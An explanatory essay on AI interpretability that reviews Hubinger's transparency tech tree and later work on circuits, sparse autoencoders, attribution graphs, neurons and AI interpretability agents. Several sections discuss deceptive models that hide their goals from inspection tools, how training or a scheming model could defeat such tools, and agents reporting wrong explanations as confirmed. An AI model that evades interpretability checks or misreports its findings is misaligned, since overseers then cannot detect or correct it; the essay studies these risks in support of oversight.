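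There was some progress at this level in 2022. Hubinger's main example was the work of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, components that complete a repeated pattern. If "Dr Okonkwo" appears early in a text and "Dr" appears again later, an induction head makes "Okonkwo" more likely to follow. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads develop in a distinct phase of training, which occurs in essentially all transformer language models. Hubinger suggested looking for similar phases when more complex behaviour develops, such as heads matching a pattern in one language with its counterpart in another.

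Level 2 of the tree is mainly preparation for level 3, which is about whether tools still work when models are trained on their output. If they do, developers could train a model until the tools indicated that it had a given best-case property, and for most such properties the model really would have it. The danger is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Hubinger proposed guarding against this by understanding what gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is doing at each step. Researchers who know why it changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model more interpretable or exploited a flaw in the tool.

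He called this the best way to protect a tool, and therefore expected level 3 to require level 2. But researchers might also show that a tool is robust by training many models against it and checking each one independently, without explaining any of the training. If they managed this, the arrow from level 2 to level 3 would be wrong.

Progress on level 3 was "essentially nonexistent" when Hubinger wrote, but he proposed some experiments that could already be run. In one, researchers would train a small model until a measure that identifies components that copy text classified all of its attention heads (the parts that carry information from one place in a text to another) as copiers. They would then study whether the model really relied on copying alone or had found ways to do other things that the measure missed. A more ambitious early goal was to use an interpretability measure in training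 to remove something that every model otherwise learns.

Even with level 3 solved, developers could guarantee properties only of the parts they had chosen. Hubinger valued level 3 mostly as a step towards level 6.

### Levels 4 to 6: anything in a non-deceptive model

Level 4 tools have to cover the whole model. They would succeed if they could reliably establish whether a given structure or property exists anywhere in any normally trained model that is not trying to evade inspection. This includes properties that people can recognise but cannot define in advance. The developer whose model produced the claim that bats are blind could use these tools to find out for certain whether it contained the correct information, which a probe cannot guarantee. Hubinger thought that such tools might solve the general problem of finding out what information a model contains. They could also show whether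 a model contains an optimiser, which is an algorithm that searches for whatever best serves some goal.

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* relaxes some requirements for this level. The tools have to work only on models that normal training would actually produce, and nobody is yet training on the tools' output. Developers may also use only designs that are easier to interpret, as long as the resulting models remain competitive.

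Hubinger guessed that the most achievable route to level 4 was through level 3, although the tree's single arrow to level 4 comes from level 1. Developers would use robust best-case tools to train a model to be transparent everywhere, and then check it. He also thought that researchers could make progress on level 4 before levels 1 to 3 were solved, and recommended auditing games, like the one Olah's team played with an image model. One team chooses where to hide a flaw in the model, so the team looking for it cannot search only the parts it finds easy. He cited *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* as an early example of work at this level. The paper tries to find where a network stores a fact, but only for facts that known prompts already bring out.

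So the tree is mostly about which problems researchers can finish first, and much less about where they should begin. Hubinger did say that really solving the lowest levels was probably the most important thing at the time, but a researcher who started with auditing games in 2022 would also have been following his advice.

Solving level 4 would let developers detect alignment problems other than deception, but it would not give them a reliable way to fix those problems. They could discard a bad model and train another, which avoids training on the tool's output. Discarding models puts much less pressure on the tool than training against it does. But Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student at University College London, pointed out in a separate discussion that a developer who keeps trying until some model passes may select one that passes because of a flaw in the tool.

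At level 5, researchers would understand what a model has learned and also why it learned it. If the model had developed an optimiser, they could identify what in the training caused that. Hubinger called this an extremely impressive level of technology. Researchers could use it to watch misaligned goals form in a model, provided the model was not deceptive, but they would still have no way to remove those goals using interpretability alone.

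At level 6, developers could reliably prevent a model from thinking in a particular way. They would choose a worst-case property, such as the absence of a certain goal anywhere in the model, and train the model to have it. They could trust the result as long as the model never became deceptive. Hubinger described this as the tipping point at which he would start to believe that solving alignment was "solidly within reach".

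### Levels 7 and 8: deceptive models

Level 7 concerns whether researchers can detect deception as it develops. Their tools would have to establish what is in a model and what happened during its training, even if the model tried to prevent this. Researchers might still be unable to train the deception away.

Hubinger guessed that level 7 would be harder than level 6. Both levels involve an adversary. At level 6 it is gradient descent, which will exploit any flaw in a tool that developers train on, and at level 7 it is the deceptive model itself. Hubinger expected the model to be the harder adversary because gradient descent is simple. It works by small local steps, which researchers who had solved level 5 could understand. A deceptive model might plan as well as a person or better. It could adopt general habits of thought that make it harder to read, without knowing how its weights encode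 those thoughts. Developers might keep the details of a particular tool out of its training data, but they could hardly hide the existence of interpretability from a large language model. Gradient descent may be more dangerous in other ways, since it acts directly on the weights, which the model cannot do, and training generally uses far more computing power than running the finished model, but Hubinger gave these points less weight.

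Hubinger compared the situation to lie detection. People can beat commercial lie detectors, and he guessed that with practice they could beat any detector that current neuroscience could build. He thought they could probably also do it just by reasoning about how the device worked, though that would be harder. Researchers have much better access to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model may also have more control over its own thinking.

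The difficulty of level 7 also undermines levels 4 and 5. Tools at those levels are reliable only on models that are not deceptive, and a developer with only these tools cannot tell whether a model is deceptive. If the tools find no problem, the model might be safe, or the tools might not work on it.

Level 8 would allow developers to train a deceptive model to stop being deceptive. Hubinger called it "the holy grail". Anyone with such tools could get any kind of model they could describe, and would only have to decide which kind they wanted.

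### Precursors of deception

Hubinger placed the tipping point at level 6, even though its tools, like those at levels 4 and 5, do not work on deceptive models, and deception was the problem that worried him most. He chose level 6 because of an idea he called precursor checking, in which developers look for something that a model must have before it can become deceptive and train the model not to have it.

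His example is how far ahead a model plans. A model that deceives its developers during training gives something up now to gain later, so a model that plans only a short way ahead may have no reason to deceive them. A limit on planning may also be easier to verify than an absence of deception, because a model that isn't yet deceptive has no motive to hide its planning.

The reasoning is roughly that an untrained network has no plans, so it is not deceptive and level 6 tools work on it. Developers then use those tools during training to keep the model's planning short. If short planning rules out deception, the model stays non-deceptive and the tools keep working, so developers can continue this way until training is complete. They never need a tool that works on a deceptive model. One reader asked whether level 8 was therefore unnecessary, since developers could prevent deception instead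 of undoing it. Hubinger agreed that level 6 should be enough.

The argument fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor. Hubinger acknowledged this, and doubted whether ruling out his own example, long-range planning, would be enough. A model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave much like one with long-range plans. The precursor also has to appear early enough for developers to catch it, because if it arrives along with deception, the tools may already have stopped working and will give no warning. Avoiding this particular precursor is commercially difficult, because an AI system has to plan ahead to carry out long projects, and developers may not want to give that up.

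Nobody had shown that a suitable precursor exists. If there isn't one, level 6 no longer solves deception and the tipping point moves to level 8, which Hubinger considered much further away. Even if one exists, developers still have to decide what to train for. He expected this to be easier than the interpretability itself, because people had already described some kinds of model that seemed quite safe, such as one that simply translates what it knows into terms people understand.

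### Disputed dependencies

The broadest criticism came from a commenter who found the names "best-case" and "worst-case" confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive", but who mainly objected to the arrow from level 1 to level 4. The commenter expected partial interpretability to help somewhat with comprehensive interpretability, but thought that the hard parts would need a fundamentally different approach. The commenter also questioned the arrow from level 2 to level 3, doubting that understanding training would do much to make tools robust to it.

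The commenter proposed that researchers first learn to identify sections of a network that affect the rest only through some limited channel, rather than do more work on individual parts. They could then rule out every other interaction between those sections and the rest. Next, they would need a reliable way to connect structures inside the network with the things in the world they represent. A narrower alternative was to look only for the structures involved in goal-seeking, such as goals and search. That would require mathematical definitions precise enough to capture every dangerous version, and the commenter was not confident that it would work.

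In the constructed example with a million features, researchers taking this approach would try to prove that the 10,000 unexplained features influence the rest of the model only through, say, three numbers. If they could, they could then study what those numbers do, and perhaps limit the harm that the unexplained features could cause without explaining any of them. Nobody in the discussion showed that real networks divide up so neatly. But the example shows how somebody could reach a worst-case conclusion without completing the best-case work, a possibility that Hubinger's second reason for level 1 does not account for.

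Hubinger welcomed this kind of response and encouraged the commenter to draw another tree. The two positions are closer than they look, because Hubinger's more cautious claim is only that progress on level 1 will speed up level 4, and the commenter also expected it to help a little. They disagree about how much it would help, and therefore about whether a new researcher should spend the next few years tracing circuits or working on definitions.

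Another reader accepted the arrow from level 1 to level 4 and asked whether automation could get developers from one to the other. They might train a second network to imitate people using interpretability tools, then run it over every part of a model. Doing the same for training might get them from level 2 to level 5. Kirk answered that this would work only if all the parts were about equally hard to interpret and people just lacked the time to interpret them all. If the worst-case problems are much harder, as Kirk thought likely, there is no reason to expect a network that learned from people's successes on easy parts to succeed on the hard ones. In the constructed example, the network could learn from explanations of 990,000 features, but would have none for the 10,000 that matter.

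The same reader had suggested a second method, in which developers reward a helper network for producing evidence that a model has some unwanted property. This helper could go beyond imitating people. Any evidence it found would be useful because people could check it, but a failure to find evidence would be much harder to interpret because the helper might have missed something.

Kirk also questioned the gap in the bottom row of the grid. Hubinger gave no separate level to inspecting a finished deceptive model, because he suspected that the only real chance of understanding such a model lay in understanding its training. With good enough tools, researchers could see the model planning to evade them while it was still learning to do so. Kirk replied that this shows only that a solution to level 7 would also cover inspection, not that there is no other solution, and that a tree that leaves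 out a level based on an intuition may need redrawing when new evidence comes in. The missing level matters in practice because a regulator, or a company that downloads another developer's model, may have the finished weights but no record of the training. They could only inspect the finished model, and Hubinger's tree has no route to doing that except through understanding the training.

How much the bottom row matters depends on how likely training is to produce deceptive models. In other discussions Kirk argued that Hubinger had overestimated this likelihood. He reasoned that a deceptive model has to work out what its training rewards in order to pretend to want it. An aligned model could use the same knowledge to form its actual goal, so it isn't obvious that deception is simpler for training to produce. After talking to Hubinger, Kirk accepted his argument for one case, in which training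 favours the simplest model regardless of how training reaches it. In that case a deceptive model could have any simple goal and reason that deception would serve that goal, while an aligned model would have to store the whole training objective. Kirk still considered deception a real possibility and agreed that people needed transparency tools. But if deceptive models turned out to be rare, developers could trust a clean result from level 4 tools much more, and they would have much less need for levels 7 and 8.

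All of these arguments treat the models as fixed while the tools improve. Another commenter pointed out that models would also become many times larger, and that new designs or training methods might replace those of 2022. The commenter thought researchers could probably reach level 6 very quickly if they studied only small image networks trained on datasets such as handwritten digits. But that work might not apply to language models, and success with the language models of 2022 might not apply to the models of five years later. Hubinger's definitions partly address this problem, because level 1 requires an understanding of most trained models, and a field that could explain only digit classifiers would not have reached it. But a field that had reached level 1 could lose it when developers adopted a new design. The commenter concluded that, to be safe, the field would need enough researchers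 to keep up with the newest models and advance through the tree at the same time, which might be far harder than a single tree suggests.

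## Which ways of taking models apart have scaled?

Evan Hubinger forecast that size was the only obstacle that circuit studies had not yet faced on the way to level 1 of his tree. Chris Olah had earlier forecast how interpretability would change as models grew stronger, which Hubinger described as a curve in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. On this curve, the simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are messy, because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people. There was little evidence for the curve at the time, though Olah had found InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, more interpretable than AlexNet, a weaker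 one.

People who say that an interpretability method scales may mean that it runs on a large model, that it covers most of what the model does, or that its explanations remain faithful, meaning that the model computes its answers in the way described. A method can do one of these without the others. A probe for French takes little compute even on very large models, but it covers a single property. A circuit traced by hand may be faithful but cover only one kind of sentence.

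Gaps in coverage compound quickly. Suppose researchers have a correct account of 90% of a model's parts, and the rest are scattered at random. If an answer depends on ten parts, the chance that they can explain all ten is about 35% ($0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$). If it depends on fifty, the chance is about 0.5%.

### Circuits by hand, labels by machine

The best-known circuit of 2022 explains how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Priya and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The right answer is "Priya", and researchers call the task indirect object identification. Roughly, some attention heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, calls this a very complex circuit for a simple behaviour.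 The circuit has over two dozen heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in all, and it doesn't cover the model's neurons. The explanation was long and incomplete even though the model was small, so size was not the difficulty here.

In 2023 OpenAI tried to automate the work of interpreting neurons in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron, described what the neuron responded to, and then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Descriptions that produced better predictions scored higher. The method ran on all 307,200 neurons, but according to Cammarata, who started the project, only about 5,200 of them (1.7%) were interpretable by the most generous measure.

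Such a low score could mean that GPT-4 wrote poor descriptions or that neurons were the wrong things to describe. Much of the field accepted the second explanation. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

### How well did sparse autoencoders do?

Anthropic's alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which it tried on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. An SAE learns its features during training, but researchers choose how many it can learn and how heavily to penalise it for using many at once. With a heavier penalty, the SAE uses fewer features to represent the activations but reconstructs them less accurately.

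The basic scores for an SAE are therefore the number of features active at once and the error in the copy. Researchers can also put the copied activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. A person or another language model still has to judge whether the features mean anything. In Anthropic's small model, a rater scored neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The median feature got 12, while the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

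An SAE can get good scores without revealing much about what a model has learned. Researchers trained SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and concluded that the usual aggregate scores are often not enough to distinguish learned computation from artefacts. This may be because text itself has structure that even a random network preserves.

Researchers had more problems taking apart larger models. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams got different features from the same model. It also reports that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

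A more practical test is whether SAEs help with a task more than simpler methods do. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe did nearly perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

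This is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something researchers can already label. It is weaker evidence against using them to explore, because an SAE, unlike a probe, can suggest features that nobody thought to look for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list steering and comparing datasets or models among the uses of SAEs, but add that methods trained on labelled examples often do better.

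### What did attribution graphs explain?

Even an accurate list of features would not explain how a model gets from one feature to the next. In 2024, Olah wrote on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier this would have ranked just behind superposition among the key problems. People might be able to break a very large model into understandable pieces and still not know how to use them to understand the whole.

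*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) tackled part of this problem with attribution graphs, which show the steps a model took to produce one token of one reply. A language model's neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, which alternate with attention heads. The team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these blocks. A transcoder uses a short list of features to predict a block's output from its input, whereas an SAE copies the activations at one point. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one.

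Researchers can then swap the MLPs for the transcoder and run the result as a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were somewhat difficult, because the team excluded any that the original answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it.

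So for each prompt the team built a local version. They added back whatever the transcoder had got wrong, as unexplained "error" nodes, and fixed the attention patterns to those of the original. The output then matches exactly on that prompt, because the team has corrected every difference. Fixing these parts also makes the influence of one feature on another simple to calculate:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

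Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$, and $A_{s\to t}$ is how much $s$ contributes to $t$. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to an "Austin" feature, it contributes 1 to "Austin".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. People still have to read hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

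TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end.

A more ordinary example shows the limits better. The 18-layer model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying the right letter in the right position, to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" hardly appears. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends. The graph cannot show this because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

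Researchers have applied attribution graphs to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which they trained transcoders with up to 30 million features. But the companion paper on Haiku reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each success explains a single prompt. A replacement model built from transcoders can also give the right answer through different computations than the original, so the researchers had to check that the graphs were faithful. They turned features up or down and watched what happened in the original model. The effects generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

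### What do sparse-circuit models buy?

Anthropic accepted untidy explanations to study a model that people were using. For its sparse-circuit work, OpenAI instead trained models that were easier to explain but not in public use. Its researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training, and in the resulting models, half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain a behaviour about as complex as indirect object identification. A person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

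OpenAI also used a slightly stricter test of faithfulness. To check a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations and see whether the behaviour survives. The 2022 study took its averages over sentences of the same type, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as containing two names. OpenAI averaged over the whole range of text in the training data, so the averages no longer supply that shared information.

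The drawback is that researchers have to train a new model. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that this makes the comparison with the 2022 circuit less direct and that the approach cannot scale to frontier models. Coverage is limited even in the small models, since randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. The hope is to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and learn from it how to build the next one. The essay also suggests linking a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of text, but that would explain only a small part of the larger model.

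### Were neurons the right parts after all?

SAEs, transcoders and sparse training all respond to the assumption that neurons are unreadable. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than they are, because those comparisons used the output of an MLP, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. When they used individual neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating how much each neuron matters closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

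The main test was grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues scored a circuit by how much of that preference survives without the rest of the model:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else set to average values, $\varnothing$ is the model with all candidate parts set to average values, and $m$ is the strength of the preference. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything averaged, and 3.8 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, is measured by setting only the circuit to average values, which should remove the preference.

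In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, and altering those neurons could change the model's answer. A practical advantage of neurons is that they require no extra training to obtain. They are also part of the model itself, so there is no imperfect copy and no error node.

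The result rests on a grammar benchmark with only four sentence templates, and the evaluation used only 40 held-out pairs for each. It also shows only that neurons are good parts for tracing a circuit. Researchers could find the right 200 neurons without being able to say what most of them do.

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata revisits the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and concludes that it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with a single job and expanded from it. For example, one language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

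Cammarata also trained a version of InceptionV1 with a design that helps deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easily interpretable, but 99–100% were interpretable in the new version, which had the same size and training data. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty in interpreting the original came from its architecture. Superposition may still explain some of it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to split some of the original model's neurons into cleaner parts, as superposition would predict, though a neuron with several related branches might split in the same way.

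Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. The essay mentions similar results for models with trillions of weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from the much older GPT-2 XL had one main meaning.

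These figures are about 40 or 50 times the 1.7% from 2023, but they measure something different, so the ratio doesn't show how much more researchers now understand. In 2023 a neuron counted if GPT-4 could predict its activations well from a written description. The 2026 figures are judgements about whether a neuron or pole has one main job, which is an easier standard to meet. In 2022 researchers used another easy standard, whether a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about a neuron, and got 35% for an ordinary language model.

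The Qwen3-32B figure is for poles, and the GPT-2 XL figure is for neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then only 81% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs may be different. The result also depends on how far the rater looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a rater has to decide whether those are the same job. Cammarata acknowledges this and says readers should not rely much on the precise percentage.

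Sampling error matters far less. For 70% of a random sample of 500, the margin is about 4 percentage points either way. The same GPT-2 XL neurons look much more readable with better tools and a different standard, so the 2023 score was not a fixed property of the model. But these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from the standard.

### How strong are the objections to the neuron results?

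IBTimes UK reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". One of Nanda's objections is that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look like neurons with multiple meanings. This is a serious worry because people can easily find something in common among examples they have already seen. A cat and a car share a V shape, but both also have two bright round things at the front. The V-shape explanation is credible only if it predicts new cases, which it seems to do. Hindustan Times reports that pool tables activate the neuron but the face of a dobermann does not.

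Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made this kind of test systematic in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is one of its five authors. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description saying that a neuron responds to Colorado would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts.

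Another of their tests is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then filled in the activations that the neuron's description implied. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This tests faithfulness directly and is similar to a test that *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* had recommended. However, the researchers replaced only one neuron at a time, and small errors could accumulate if they replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions.

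Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because they found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. This supports ignoring weak activations when studying ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence for ignoring them when studying rare behaviour, because a calculation that the model performs once in a million passages has almost no effect on average loss.

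Nanda also objects that an explanation of a neuron may be incomplete. Even if researchers know what it does in most situations, it may do something else in combination with other neurons. Hindustan Times gives the whimsical example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a representation of socks is also active. This is the gap between the best case and the worst case in Hubinger's tree, and making a higher percentage of neurons readable does not close it.

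Anthropic has published results that support Cammarata on a narrower point. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", but the neuron has one simple effect on the output.

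A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, since a neuron could add different concepts at different times and still pass the test. They also answered two other objections to dividing models into neurons. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

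In the second part of the study, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks, and the results resembled those for SAEs. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Readable parts therefore do not automatically make better detectors, and the case for neurons depends more on tasks without labels or tasks that require explaining why a model did something.

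### Was size the only obstacle?

Hubinger was right that size would not stop circuit methods from running. Attribution graphs work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and neuron studies have reached models with trillions of weights. But he underestimated the other obstacles, which appear even in small models. Researchers disagreed about which parts to study, and two of their choices, SAE features and MLP outputs, turned out to have serious faults. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of faithfulness, so researchers have to use weaker ones. If size were the only problem, these methods would score well on small models.

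If Cammarata is right about neurons, Hubinger's forecast looks better than it did in 2024, because much of the remaining work would be describing neurons and tracing their connections, which is repetitive, and AI agents might do most of it. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a press summary. The summary also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

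Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Cammarata estimates how many poles someone could describe after looking at them, whereas hardly anyone has looked at most of the neurons in a top model. Describing a neuron also doesn't explain how the model combines it with thousands of others, or how the attention heads select what to pass on. Researchers are still far from Level 1, which requires a reliable understanding of most of the important parts of most models. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's warning that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

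### Do larger models become easier to read?

Cammarata's results give some support to the middle of Olah's curve, where models become more readable as they improve. A larger share of Qwen3-32B seems readable than of the far smaller and weaker GPT-2 XL. But the two figures use different units, and the models differ in age and design as well as size.

The experiments with InceptionV1 are better controlled, and they count against Olah's explanation of the messy stretch, which is that a lack of capacity produces confused concepts. Cammarata trained the improved version at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at all of them. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If Olah's explanation were right, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to read.

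Even if a larger model's parts are easier to read, the whole model may not be, because it also has more parts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues, in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token was about 20 times as high in the largest model, because it has many more neurons in total. Olah's curve has a single axis for how interpretable a model is, but in Gemma 3 the share and the number, both natural measures of interpretability, move in opposite directions. The number matters more to a researcher who wants to explain a whole answer.

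Both measures are for models that nobody designed to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models designed to be readable keep their advantage as they grow. The team, at the company Guide Labs, built a pipeline that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts. The team then trained language models with a concept module just before the output. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the known concepts, other concepts that the model learns without labels, and a remainder.

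The researchers trained four families of models, with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of computing power. Models with the module performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. As computing power increased, the models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The largest model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

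This is the clearest evidence so far that models can become more readable as they grow, and it answers some of the earlier doubts about readable designs. However, Steerling-8B is still much smaller than frontier models, and the exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. An ordinary transformer determines which concepts are present, and the concept module does not show how. The design scales well in how much of the output it covers, but a developer who wants to know why the model treated a concept as relevant still needs the other methods.

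Nobody has yet tested the end of Olah's curve, where concepts become alien. Current methods are badly suited to it because they count a neuron as readable when a person or a language model can describe it in familiar terms. A neuron with a precise but alien function would look like one with no clear function. The 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B that remain unexplained might include some with alien functions. Researchers could start by checking whether any unexplained neurons have strong and consistent effects on the model's answers, which merely noisy neurons should not have.

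## Can AI systems do the interpreting as models grow?

If a person could work out what a neuron does in five minutes, describing all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take them about 13 years of full-time work, and current models are far larger. Most roadmaps, including Hubinger's, therefore assume that AI systems will do most of the inspecting, as GPT-4 did for GPT-2 XL in 2023.

Researchers have tried two ways of using AI systems to interpret models. In one, a general-purpose language model works as an agent and runs the experiments that a human researcher would run. This leaves a record of experiments that a person can repeat. In the other, researchers train a network to read another model's activations and describe them in words. The trained network answers a question in one step, but nobody can see how it got the answer.

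### Agents that run the experiments

Software can already find many circuits automatically, but people still do most of the work of explaining what each part does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent looked at some results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could ask to swap activations between prompts, see which words an attention head attended to, or convert intermediate activations into the words they favoured. It made about 14 such requests per component on average.

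The agent's explanations of six published circuits were competitive with those of human experts but didn't consistently match them. But a language model that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go did about as well, so the agent's freedom to design experiments had added little.

Agreement with experts was also a poor test. Claude seemed to have memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Experts had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the head attended most to that token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would have scored lower for disagreeing with the experts.

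Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided both problems in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) by using 84 small networks built from known programs, then retrained to resemble ordinary networks, so they knew the role of each of the 163 components in advance. Their agent had to form a hypothesis about a component, test it by intervention, and try again if the test refuted it.

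The best of four language models chose the right role out of five for 79% of components. That result is less impressive because 72 of the components have the same role, so always guessing it would score 44%. The best average score for written descriptions of the components was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuits were also small, averaging about two components each. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a circuit that nobody had designed, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B.

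The stronger models usually started with hypotheses that fitted the evidence. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Newer models are likely to fix the code errors. Badly designed tests are more dangerous, because the agent may report a wrong explanation as confirmed.

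### Predictive Concept Decoders

Jacob Steinhardt, of the research lab Transluce, favours the second design. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025) proposes three steps. Researchers first choose a task that a system can do well only if it has learned something about a network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. They then train an interpretability assistant on a large amount of data for that task. Finally, they make what the assistant has learned available to people. Steinhardt calls this approach "scalable by design" because researchers can improve the assistant by adding data and computing power.

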